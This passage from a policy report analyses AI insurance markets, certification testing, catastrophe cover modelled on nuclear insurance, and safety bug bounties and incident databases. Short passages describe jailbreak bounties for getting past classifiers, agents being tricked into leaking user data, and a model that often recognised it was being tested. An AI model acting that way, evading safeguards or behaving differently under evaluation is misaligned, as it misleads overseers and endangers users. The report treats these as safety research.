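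Coverage also depends on a policy's definitions. Bloomberg Law warns that some affirmative policies cover only a named model used for a named purpose, and that others exclude systems whose workings the client cannot explain. A vendor that switches models every few months could lose its cover if it forgets to update the policy's list of models. An addition to AXA XL's cyber policy covers companies that build or deploy their own generative AI, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT.

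Small and medium-sized American businesses may soon have more choice of AI insurance. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy that Cowbell plans to offer them from January 2027. It would cover cases such as an agent making a payment without the required approval or running up a large bill for AI use.

### AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs policy

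AIUC has linked a standard, a set of tests and an insurance policy more closely than its rivals have. It developed the standard, AIUC-1, with researchers from MIT, Stanford and the American research nonprofit MITRE. The standard covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. CSIS reports that outside assessors check certified companies every quarter.

ElevenLabs, whose software lets businesses build agents that talk to callers, was the first company to obtain insurance this way. In a typical test, an assessor might try to trick a voice agent into revealing another customer's details. ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, which gave insurers enough evidence to cover them. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that the policy covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy.

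One set of tests can serve all of ElevenLabs' customers, and the company can advertise the policy when it sells to cautious buyers.

There are too few tests to rule out rare faults. If ElevenLabs spread them evenly, each category received about 417. Even if those tests were a random sample of attempted attacks, an agent that passed all of them could still fail up to 0.7% of such attacks, or about one in 140, at the usual 95% confidence level. Coverager reports that ElevenLabs' platform runs more than three million voice agents. Most callers are not attacking them, so far fewer than 0.7% of calls should go wrong, but a rare fault could still affect many people.

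Most praise for the system comes from people who profit from it. In FinTech Global's *ElevenLabs unveils first AI insurance for voice agents*, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says that leading insurers are confident in the certification and that ElevenLabs has proved the model works at scale. The policy shows that some insurers will risk money on the certificate, which is better evidence than an endorsement, but it does not yet show that certified agents cause fewer losses.

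### Mapping the cover

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), Leung, Zhang and colleagues tried to work out which AI risks companies can insure. In May 2026 they compared 55 types of threat, from false outputs to poisoned training data, with 26 items from the insurance market. Fourteen of the items were affirmative AI products, six were older types of insurance and six were sets of actual or expected exclusions.

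Three people independently classified each of the 1,430 combinations as affirmative, silent, excluded or without a public position, using insurers' publications, regulatory filings and press reports. They used AI models to help find sources. When they disagreed, they discussed the case, and if they still could not agree, they chose the more cautious classification.

Insurers' positions were visible for only 461 combinations. Cover was affirmative in 243 of these (52.7%), silent in 127 (27.5%) and excluded in 91 (19.7%). AIUC's product covered 44 of the 55 threats, Armilla's 30, Testudo's 22 and Munich Re's 12. Berkley's exclusion for directors and professionals removed cover for 39 threats.

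These figures reflect what insurers advertise more than what their contracts cover. Leung and colleagues counted a risk as covered if an insurer's website named it, even though the policy's conditions might prevent payment. They therefore treat the affirmative share as an upper limit. The share also depends on which products they included. A policy with a few dozen clients counts as much as a type of insurance that almost every company buys, and more than half the items included were AI products.

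CSIS reproduces a table, based on work by Aon, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight ordinary types of corporate insurance and lists 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. A business that has only ordinary policies may therefore have large gaps in its coverage, even though specialists advertise cover for most of the same risks.

In a companion study, researchers compared the threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but the researchers found no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. This suggests that insurers did not choose risks mainly by how often they appeared in the news or public records. It doesn't prove that insurers chose the wrong risks, because public reports probably miss less visible problems such as drift.

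### When every client uses the same model

Insurance works best when clients have accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 AI vendors, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays an average of $10 million a year. The standard deviation of the number of losses is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1, so in most years the insurer pays between $7 million and $13 million. With $20 million available, it could pay every claim in more than 99.8% of years.

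Now suppose all 1,000 vendors use the same model. It fails once in a hundred years on average, and each failure costs every vendor $1 million. The insurer's average cost is still $10 million a year, but it owes nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the model fails. An insurer with $20 million could pay only 2% of those claims.

The insurer could hold $1 billion in reserve, but this would be expensive. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting their money at risk, the reserve costs $80 million a year, or $80,000 per vendor. A vendor would have to pay at least $90,000 for protection against an average loss of $10,000. If losses were independent and the reserve were $20 million, the minimum would be $11,600.

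The insurer could also spread its clients among different models. If four models each had 250 vendors and failed independently, one failure would cost $250 million. The chance of at least one failure in a year would rise to about 4%, but the insurer would need much less in reserve. To spread clients this way, the insurer has to know which model each one depends on, including models inside software bought from someone else.

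A cap on total payments is simpler. If the insurer limited its payments for any one model failure to $100 million, each vendor would receive $100,000 of its $1 million loss. The insurer would survive, but each vendor would have to bear the other $900,000 itself.

Real failures are unlikely to be this uniform. A faulty model might mishandle only one kind of request, and vendors that check its outputs would catch some errors. But disruptions with a common cause do happen. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 affected every customer of those models at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses.

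Leung and colleagues found no product that covered this accumulation of losses across many clients. They expect insurers to respond by limiting or excluding cover for losses that begin with a failure at a model provider. Deployers would then have cover for their own mistakes but less for the provider's, which they are least able to prevent. The same problem is harder to solve when insuring a frontier developer's own catastrophic liability.

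### Safer clients or only a price?

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance, which has developed in a similar way. The first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s, with narrow cover and low limits. Verisk's ISO later wrote forms that excluded digital losses from ordinary policies, while specialists sold separate cover. Large data breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers better records for setting prices. CSIS estimates that the cyber market took about twenty years to mature.

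A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which CSIS summarises, found that cyber insurance grew without doing much to improve security. According to the study, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed clients who paid ransoms to hackers, which may have helped finance more attacks.

Short contracts could produce the same result in AI. Suppose an insurer spends $20,000 on testing a client's agent, which reduces expected claims by $10,000 a year. If the client leaves after one year, the insurer loses money and a rival gets a safer client without paying for the testing. An insurer also can't pay for a $200,000 audit out of a $30,000 premium. Testing makes more sense when many clients share the cost, as ElevenLabs' customers do, or when the vendor pays for it to win sales.

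Even an insurer that tests carefully has limited reasons to prevent harm. If the policy pays at most $1 million, the insurer loses the same amount from a $1 million accident as from a $100 million one.

CSIS argues that cyber insurers priced risk without reducing it because they could not see inside their clients' systems and did not share incident records. It wants public bodies to help AI insurers do both, partly by licensing independent verifiers. The explanation is plausible, but Fathom, which promotes that kind of verification, sponsored the research. Elsewhere, the CSIS report says that cyber underwriters' requirements determined companies' security in practice, which is hard to reconcile with Schwarcz and Wolff's findings.

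AI insurers may not be able to copy cyber insurers' security checklists either. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports a claim by Erin Kenneally that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells evidence to underwriters, so she benefits if they think their current methods are inadequate. But the claim is plausible for many AI errors, such as a clinical agent inventing a drug allergy, which a strong password would not prevent.

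Claims records could settle some of this disagreement. In mid-2026 Leung and colleagues found no published records of how losses developed over time for any of the affirmative products they studied. Armilla and AIUC were too new to have much history, and Munich Re did not publish separate results for aiSure. Even good records would need careful reading, because companies that pass a demanding test may have been safer than others before they applied. A fair comparison would follow similar companies with and without the insurer's requirements.

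Demand is also uncertain. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers that CSIS cites, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI threats, and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But in November 2026 Kenneally said most companies had not bought AI-specific policies. Some may not want to pay, and others may think their existing policies protect them.

Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI are exaggerated. They note that insurers have already paid some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber risk. The products from Munich Re, Armilla, Testudo and AIUC support this expectation, since all of them appeared without a law requiring businesses to buy them. Abraham and Sharkey may well be right that such a market will grow without public design, but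 Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence suggests that it could do so without making deployers much safer.

A modest form of public design would require insurers to state whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed such a rule for cyber losses on its own market from 2019, and CSIS wants American state regulators to set a similar deadline for AI. Researchers from AIUC, other insurance companies and AI developers have made the same proposal. AIUC would profit if more companies discovered that they had no cover, but those companies would also learn about the gap before an accident. The rule would not require insurers to cover AI, and some would probably respond by excluding it.

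## Insurance against catastrophes caused by frontier AI

The specialist AI insurers advertise limits of up to $50 million per client. That may cover most mistakes by a clinical AI agent, but a catastrophe could cost hundreds or thousands of times as much. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion and the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at roughly $16 trillion.

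Cristian Trout argues that insurers could help prevent AI catastrophes if governments made frontier developers buy cover from the right kind of insurer. He works for AIUC, the startup that sells insurance for AI agents, and such a law might bring it business. He finished the underlying research before he joined, and AIUC did not pay for it.

### Why insurers stop short of catastrophes

Insurers have limited capital. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025), the biggest property and liability policies pay a few billion dollars, and a company that combines several might get $20 billion of coverage. American property and liability insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion more than they expect to owe, but that money backs all their policies, including those for homeowners and drivers.

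Insurers also dislike risks with no record of past losses. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might sell a frontier developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Cyber cover usually costs 0.5% of the limit or less. At 8%, premiums would add up to the full limit every twelve and a half years, so a developer that believes catastrophes are much rarer than that will think the policy a bad deal. Trout expects that insurers won't offer cover much above $500 million.

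A disaster can also drive insurers out of a market. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Policies that now cover AI risks without mentioning them could change just as quickly.

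The largest developers have the least need for an outside insurer. Google and Microsoft already own captives, which insure only their parent company. A company that can easily survive a $500 million loss saves money by bearing the risk itself instead of paying an insurer's expenses and profit. But then no outside insurer has money at stake or a reason to inspect the company.

### When a developer cannot pay

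A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it may cause. Suppose a developer could pay at most $10 billion in damages. Each year, its models have a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, for which it would be fully liable. A safety programme costing $300 million a year would halve that chance.

The programme is worth its cost for society because it reduces expected damage by $500 million a year (0.5% of $100 billion). But the developer can lose only $10 billion, so the programme reduces its expected loss by only $50 million a year. That is less than the programme costs, so the developer does better to skip it and risk bankruptcy.

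Insurance can narrow this gap if the insurer charges safer developers less. Suppose the policy pays first, the developer then pays from its own $10 billion, and the premium equals the insurer's expected payout.

| Developer's position | What halving the risk saves it each year |
|---|---|
| No insurance | $50 million |
| $2 billion of cover, premium reflects safety | $60 million |
| $20 billion of cover, premium reflects safety | $150 million |
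| $20 billion of cover, premium ignores safety | $50 million |
| Enough money to pay all $100 billion | $500 million |

Even $20 billion of cover would not make the $300 million programme worthwhile for the developer, but it would justify a $120 million programme that the developer would otherwise refuse. But if the premium ignores safety, insurance does nothing to prevent the $100 billion catastrophe and makes the developer careless about smaller ones, because the insurer would pay the whole bill for a $15 billion accident that would otherwise bankrupt the developer.

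A judgment-proof company has no financial reason to buy insurance voluntarily, since most of the payout would go to victims it could never have paid. This is the standard argument for compulsory liability insurance. Trout cites studies of environmental damage, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies, that found both this problem and some success with compulsory insurance.

Trout nevertheless concludes that judgment-proofness is not the main problem among large AI developers. He asked whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many startups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors. Anthropic's position has since improved. Trout put its annualised revenue at about $2 billion, but it took in $16.3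 billion in the first half of 2026.

Trout's test shows that insurance would add little to the largest companies' ability to pay, but it doesn't show that they could pay for every catastrophe they might cause. In the example, a developer that could pay $20 billion would still leave victims with $80 billion of losses. Trout also guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. If he is right, something other than a shortage of assets is making developers take too little care.

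### Trout's two steps

Insurance tends to make people less careful, so it reduces harm only if insurers do enough to outweigh that moral hazard. Trout first looks for reasons why companies would take too little care without insurance, because an insurer can improve little if customers and courts already make a company careful. He then asks whether insurers would work hard enough to correct that lack of care.

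In frontier AI, he finds the strongest distortions in rare, severe accidents that harm people who are not customers. Competition encourages developers to make models that invent fewer facts, because doing so can win business from rivals. Preventing an accident that may never happen wins few customers, and a startup that falls behind while working on prevention may lose its investors. Rivals also benefit from safety research they did not pay for, and from a developer preventing an accident that would hurt the whole industry's reputation.

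Overconfidence makes the problem worse, because startup founders are prone to it and the developer willing to move fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Companies may also expect a government to rescue them or their victims.

Trout supports this diagnosis partly with a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples included biased AI decisions, from which he infers that work on catastrophes is especially neglected. The survey is weak evidence for this because it measured opinions about priorities rather than what developers spend.

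On the second step, Trout finds that insurers work hardest when they have a few large clients and could lose a great deal on each. People in the industry told him that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million. Insurers can learn about small, frequent losses by selling cheap policies and waiting for claims, but catastrophes cost too much to learn about this way, so insurers have to study them beforehand.

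Pollution insurance fits this pattern. In the studies that Trout reviews, insurance for small, frequent pollution had little benefit or sometimes made pollution worse, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

Insurers have the most room to improve safety when they cover catastrophes, but the market for this insurance is the least likely to form by itself. Overconfident developers will not seek cover, and insurers without records of past losses would rather exclude the risk. Trout concludes that governments would have to intervene in both supply and demand.

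Trout's argument also depends on liability. If a criminal uses a model to attack a water company and the courts do not hold the developer responsible, the developer's insurer pays nothing and has no reason to test the safeguards. He accepts that insurers struggle with deliberate crime and with harms that nobody can trace to a particular company. Insurers, like hospitals, might therefore not fund the misuse audit unless the law made developers liable for such attacks.

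### Four ways to carry the risk

Companies and governments could provide catastrophe cover in several ways besides ordinary insurance. A company could set up a captive, which is an insurer it owns, or join a mutual, which belongs to all its policyholders. In a joint underwriting association, many insurers share a risk that few would take alone, sometimes because the government requires them to. A government backstop pays losses above the amount that private insurers cover.

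| Arrangement | Independence from developers | Source of capital | Ability to monitor | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captive | None | The developer, and any insurers that share the captive's risk | As much as its parent allows | Almost none |
| Mutual | Partial, since developers own it together | Members | High if members lend it experts | Can set conditions and surcharges if enough members agree |
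| Joint underwriting association | High | Many insurers | Has to hire experts | Strong if cover is compulsory |
| Government backstop | High, but open to political pressure | Taxpayers | Low without a regulator or a private insurer | Can attach conditions to its promise |

Trout prefers a mutual because all its members would benefit from fewer accidents. Suppose the earlier example had four such developers, and a catastrophe at one would cost each of the other three $25 billion in lost business. One developer's $300 million programme would then save each rival $125 million a year but save the developer itself only $50 million, so no developer would pay for it alone. If a mutual required all four to adopt the programme, each would spend $300 million and save $425 million.

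The result depends on one developer's accident hurting its rivals. If customers would move to those rivals instead, members would have less reason to vote for expensive safeguards. They might also hesitate to let rivals' engineers inspect their systems. Nuclear operators have lent staff to shared safety bodies, but American electricity companies mostly held local monopolies when those arrangements began, so they risked less by sharing information.

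A mutual with four members also cannot spread risk well. If each member has a 1% chance each year of a $2 billion claim, the mutual pays nothing in about 96% of years. The average annual cost is $20 million per member, but if members contributed only that amount, the mutual would need 25 years to save enough for one claim. Members would have to put in capital at the start or promise to pay after an accident. Trout accepts that pooling works poorly for such risks and expects most of the benefit to come from prevention.

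A joint underwriting association would be more independent, but Trout expects it to charge more and have a more hostile relationship with developers. A government has far more money than either, but it can encourage carelessness if it doesn't charge riskier companies more. The US oil spill fund gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful oil company pays the same rate as a careless one. Trout considers such a fund reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

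### How nuclear power combined them

The American nuclear power industry has used an insurance pool, a mutual insurer and a government backstop at the same time. In the industry's early years, electricity companies would not build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not provide it. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to solve this problem. The act concentrated liability on the plant operator, required operators to carry insurance, and promised government money for losses above the insured amount.

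Insurers combined their capital in a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), to cover harm to the public. Operators later formed a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to cover their own losses, such as damage to a plant.

The insurance pool ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers less safe. Its ratings correlate with the findings of the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and with a safety index from the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. So ANI appears to measure real differences in safety between plants, but the correlations do not show how much its surcharges improved safety.

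The pool did not overcome the shortage of capital. Adjusted for inflation, ANI's maximum cover has not risen substantially since 1957. Price-Anderson also came to rely on deferred premiums, which operators pay only after a serious accident. Reitze and Rowe (1987) argued that these gave only the illusion of cover, that the scheme was badly underfunded and that many victims would receive too little or nothing. They wanted electricity companies to build their own compensation fund if insurers would not provide enough cover. A deferred premium costs little in a normal year, so it gives an operator less reason to reduce its risk. The operator also may not have the cash when the premium comes due.

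An AI insurance scheme modeled on the one for nuclear power could still leave most of the losses from a catastrophe unfunded. Its value would then depend mainly on whether insurers could judge the danger and make developers reduce it.

### One in 400 or one in 20,000?

Trout's most striking evidence that insurers can judge rare dangers comes from nuclear power. He reports that insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), while a government-commissioned report in 1975 had estimated one per 20,000. Trout says the insurers' estimate was closer to the actual rate.

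The first number is a probability that Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) inferred from the money that nuclear insurance programmes collected, not a forecast that the insurers published. *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* estimates the cost of a fund to pay for closing down reactors, and includes separate estimates from accident history and from the 1975 report.

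It is hard to infer a probability from a premium. Suppose an operator pays $1 million a year for a policy that would pay out $200 million. If the whole premium covers expected losses, the insurer thinks the chance of a claim is one in 200 a year. If half of it covers expenses, profit and a margin for error, the implied chance is one in 400. A cautious insurer may also charge a high price because it doesn't know the probability.

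The two figures may also describe different events. The government report estimated how often a reactor's core would melt. Chernick and colleagues used insurance policies that covered plant owners' own losses, and an accident can be very expensive for an owner without damaging the core, as happened in the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

The insurers also had evidence that the government's experts lacked in 1975. Trout says the insurers' pricing was accurate at least as early as the 1970s, but Chernick and colleagues used insurance data for 1981, when insurers could take into account the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

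The accident suggests that the government report was too optimistic. Suppose American reactors had run for 500 reactor-years by then. The chance of at least one such accident would have been about 2.5% if the true frequency was one in 20,000 reactor-years, 39% if it was one in 1,000, and 71% if it was one in 400. One accident cannot show that the insurers' figure was right, and anyone who knew about it could have reached a similar figure by dividing the 500 reactor-years by one accident.

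As evidence that the insurers were more accurate, Trout cites a later NRC staff report, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor 1992). The staff collected failures that might have led to core damage, estimated the chance that each would have done so, and added up the results for each year. The yearly totals fell greatly between the 1970s and the 1980s. The staff trusted this trend but warned of "large uncertainties" in the absolute frequency, which one would need to know to decide between one in 400 and one in 20,000.

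The industry had already challenged this method. According to a letter, NRC (1983), INPO thought an earlier study of the same kind had overestimated the frequency of severe core damage by a factor of thirty. INPO's own calculation was probably too favourable, because it added years of operation up to 1982 but not the near-accidents of 1979 to 1982. But if one in 400 were thirty times too high, the true figure would be one in 12,000, much closer to the government's estimate. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned that regulators should not rely mainly on engineering estimates of risk, because there were so few data on real accidents.

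Trout also gives insurers considerable credit for making American reactors safer. The NRC staff attributed the improvement largely to requirements imposed after Three Mile Island, such as those for better emergency pumps, control rooms and operator training. They also credited work by INPO and the operators, and said nobody could measure how much each had contributed. Insurers may have helped, but the staff's report is not evidence that they did.

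The nuclear record therefore offers some evidence that a specialist insurer will inspect its clients carefully, but much less that insurers can accurately estimate the risk of a catastrophe before the first one happens.

### Schwarcz and Wolff's case against relying on insurers

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurance did little to improve security, expect liability insurers to do little for AI safety either. Insurers will struggle to tell how dangerous a developer's models are, so they will base premiums on things they can check, such as the company's size and the industries it serves. A developer that halved its risk would therefore pay the same premium as before.

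They also expect insurers to exclude many of the risks from coverage. A liability insurer can reduce its payments without reducing harm. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because the findings could have been used as evidence of negligence. This lowered the insurer's legal risk, but the client learned less about how to prevent another attack.

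Trout accepts much of this but replies, among other things, that premiums based on size would still make it more expensive to deploy AI widely, which could slow the race between developers. The effect might be small, though, since a premium of $150 million would be less than half a percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026.

A more promising reply is that an insurer can require specific safeguards without knowing exactly how much each reduces the risk. Cyber insurers, for example, now often require clients to use a second proof of identity as well as a password. An AI insurer would have less evidence for choosing its requirements, because nobody has a record of which safeguards prevent catastrophes.

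Trout also points out that insurers can test an AI model much more cheaply than a nuclear plant. Tests can reveal faults, but they are less useful if the model recognises that it is being tested, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did. Insurers would probably need the kind of internal access that METR and Apollo have had to negotiate for.

Trout recommends no-fault liability for certain catastrophes so that insurers focus on preventing harm rather than on legal defence. If the developer has to pay whether or not it was negligent, hiding evidence of negligence doesn't save its insurer money. He cites American workers' compensation, which in the 1910s made employers responsible for workplace injuries. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though machinery and working practices also changed for other reasons.

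The two sides agree that an insurance market on its own would not do enough. They disagree about how far the lessons from cyber insurance apply to a single insurer with a few very large AI policies. Such an insurer would keep more of the benefit of its safety work than competing cyber insurers do. Nuclear insurance shows that an insurer of this kind can take inspection seriously, but nuclear insurers did so in a slower industry with a powerful regulator.

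### Compulsory catastrophe cover

Trout proposes a law that would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophes. Each developer would need perhaps $2 billion or more of cover. Policies could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, harms from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or wide disruption caused by AI agents. The insurer would need a high financial-strength rating, and captive insurers would not qualify.

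The government would first encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they failed to form one, it could make insurers provide the cover through a joint underwriting association. It might also promise to pay for losses too large for either to cover, in return for fees and conditions.

A broader law might look tougher but achieve less. If every business that builds or uses AI needed $100 million of cover, insurers would spread their attention over thousands of clients. If the law allowed exclusions, insurers would exclude catastrophes. If it allowed captive insurers, the largest developers would insure themselves and carry on as before.

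The $2 billion figure is small beside the losses that worry Trout. In the judgment-proof example, it raises the developer's own incentive to halve its risk by only $10 million a year, from $50 million to $60 million. Halving the risk would save the insurer $10 million a year in expected claims, which could pay for a small team of inspectors but not for the $300 million safety programme. Trout argues that raising the limit beyond a certain point would add little safety.

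The insurer's power to refuse cover could matter more than its premiums. If a developer could not operate without cover, the insurer could require the developer to pay for the $300 million programme. A joint underwriting association, Trout's second choice, might do so because its owners would not bear the cost. A mutual, his first choice, would probably do so only if its members feared for the industry's reputation. The association might therefore be stricter, though it might also require safeguards that cost more than they are worth.

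The most obvious objection to the proposal is that AI catastrophes are hard to price. Trout replies that insurers price rare dangers fairly well once they know about them. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped with Covid-19, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. He therefore wants the law to make AI insurers work through possible catastrophes in advance. They would then be less likely to overlook a danger, but they still would not know whether its chance is one in 100 or one in 10,000, because they lack the kind of records that life insurers had from earlier epidemics.

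A premium that is too low makes risky development look safe, and one that is too high may force smaller developers to stop while the largest continue. Trout suggests requiring less cover from developers that do less. He also warns that halting all AI development because no insurer will offer a policy would be a hollow victory.

Critics also worry that insurers would lobby to limit developers' liability, since that would reduce the claims they pay. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby against such limits, that courts often award more against insured defendants, and that one study found that insurers had surprisingly little influence on American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s. This evidence is less reassuring for a mutual, because its owners would be a handful of very rich companies that would all save money if the law limited their liability, and they could cooperate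 through the mutual itself.

The last objection is that governments might leave safety to the insurer and fail to build their own expertise. Trout replies that private and public rules can support each other, and that insurers sometimes develop a safety measure and then lobby to make it compulsory, as they did with airbags. Nuclear insurers did not replace the NRC, which could order changes that premiums alone would not have justified. An AI insurer would have no financial interest in losses above its $2 billion limit, so someone else would have to address them.

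## Shared incident records and bug bounties

AI insurers have few past losses to work from, and auditors and developers also need to know how AI systems have failed elsewhere. Bug bounties and shared incident records collect this information. A bug bounty pays outsiders who find a flaw and report it privately to the company responsible. A shared incident record lists past failures so that others can avoid them. Developers pay for bug bounties without any law requiring it, but incident records rely mostly on donors, volunteers and governments.

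### From scope to reward

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single prompt that gets a model to answer a range of questions it should refuse. The program covered GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Researchers applied between April and June, and those OpenAI accepted had to get answers to five biological safety questions in a new conversation without setting off its moderation. The first to succeed would earn the full reward, and OpenAI could pay smaller amounts for partial success. In any bounty, once someone reports a flaw, the company has to reproduce it, pay the finder and fix it.

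A bug bounty can save a developer far more than it costs. Suppose an undiscovered jailbreak has a 10% chance of costing the developer $5 million in damages and lost business. Learning about it first saves $500,000 on average, for a reward of $50,000 and perhaps $20,000 of staff time. If nobody finds a flaw, the developer pays no reward. The developer also keeps most of the benefit, because it doesn't have to tell its rivals about the flaw.

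The researchers bear more of the risk. If 20 equally skilled people compete for $25,000, and the chance that one of them succeeds is 50%, each can expect to earn $625 on average, or about six hours' pay at $100 an hour. Some will take part out of curiosity or for the prestige. But few people can afford to spend weeks looking for a flaw on those terms, so an unclaimed reward is weak evidence that a model is safe.

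OpenAI has since turned its biological bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty*. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* rewards people for finding universal jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers. An earlier round paid up to $25,000, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. OpenAI also has a broader safety bounty, and Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives its top reward as $7,500.

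| Programme | What earns a reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological | A universal jailbreak that passes a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, model safety | A universal jailbreak that gets past its filters | $25,000 in an earlier round |
| OpenAI, general safety | Repeatable, serious abuse risks, such as tricking an agent into leaking a user's data | $7,500 |

Two facts may help explain why developers pay the most to prevent biological attacks, even though the victims would mostly be strangers. The $50,000 reward is far less than the price of the $2 million misuse audit that hospitals would not fund, and Anthropic built the filters it was testing to meet its own policy on releasing dangerous models. The rewards may still be too low. A developer that expects a jailbreak to cost it $500,000 has no financial reason to offer more than that, even if the expected harm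 to society is $50 million.

### Flaws that earn nothing

OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. This is sensible, since paying for every rude answer would be impractical. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific, practical remedy. A clinical agent that makes more errors with certain accents harms patients, but the problem may have no such remedy, so a researcher who spends a month documenting it might earn nothing.

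Another gap is the handling of flaws shared by several developers' models. If one jailbreak works on five companies' models, its finder may have to make five reports under five sets of rules. The first company to pay has little reason to warn the other four. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. It also called for developers to accept a wide range of reports and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. Its third proposal was shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it might affect. The first two proposals would make reporting easier and safer, but someone would have to pay for the shared infrastructure, which would benefit many companies at once.

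Some models have no obvious company to run a bounty. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A developer can add a new filter to its own service but cannot repair copies already on other people's machines.

### Free riding

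Suppose 20 companies use AI agents that can make similar mistakes, and one discovers that its agent confuses two drug names. Reporting the fault to a public record would cost that company $500,000, with $50,000 in staff time and $450,000 in lost business and legal claims. The other 19 would each save $100,000 by fixing the fault before it caused harm, for a total of $1.9 million. But the company that found the fault gains nothing from reporting it, because it already knows about it, so it stays silent.

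If every company had one such incident a year and reported it, each would pay $500,000 and save $1.9 million from the others' reports. But a company that stayed silent while the others reported would save the same $1.9 million without paying the $500,000. Economists call this free riding, and it is harder to solve than a cold-start problem because even if all 20 companies reported at first, they would stop.

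One remedy is to let companies read the record only if they report their own incidents. Taking part would then be worth $1.4 million a year to each company. A member could still hide its worst incidents. If the penalty were a year's expulsion, hiding one report would be profitable unless the chance of being caught exceeded about 36%. A closed record would also shut out insurers and auditors, which may have no incidents of their own to report.

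Sharing incident records benefits others. Matias and Zhang report that after the Hugging Face break-in, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

### The AI Incident Database

The best-known public record, the AI Incident Database, avoids part of the problem because it accepts reports of a company's failures from researchers and the public as well as developers. It had more than 1,200 incidents by November 2025, including investment scams, data leaks and car crashes, according to VCU's *The AI Incident Database* (2025). Outsiders can only report failures they know about, so the database probably misses those that a company notices and quietly fixes.

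The Responsible AI Collaborative, a partnership of research organisations, runs the database with staff and volunteers. Its support has come largely from nonprofits. Open Philanthropy recommended a $100,000 grant to maintain the database, and the Mozilla Foundation gave the Collaborative an award from its technology fund. The Digital Safety Research Institute announced a partnership with the Collaborative in *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*. The institute is part of the nonprofit side of UL, which began as Merrill's electrical laboratory.

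Many people use the database, but few pay for it. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, reports more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and says that central banks, companies and researchers rely on the data. In December, traffic exceeded what the servers could handle for free, and hosting costs jumped. McGregor thinks philanthropy is poorly suited to paying for maintenance. He also found that while the database was asking for donations, companies were paying Google to reach its readers, and their advertisements filled the first page of results for its web address.

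### What rival developers tell each other

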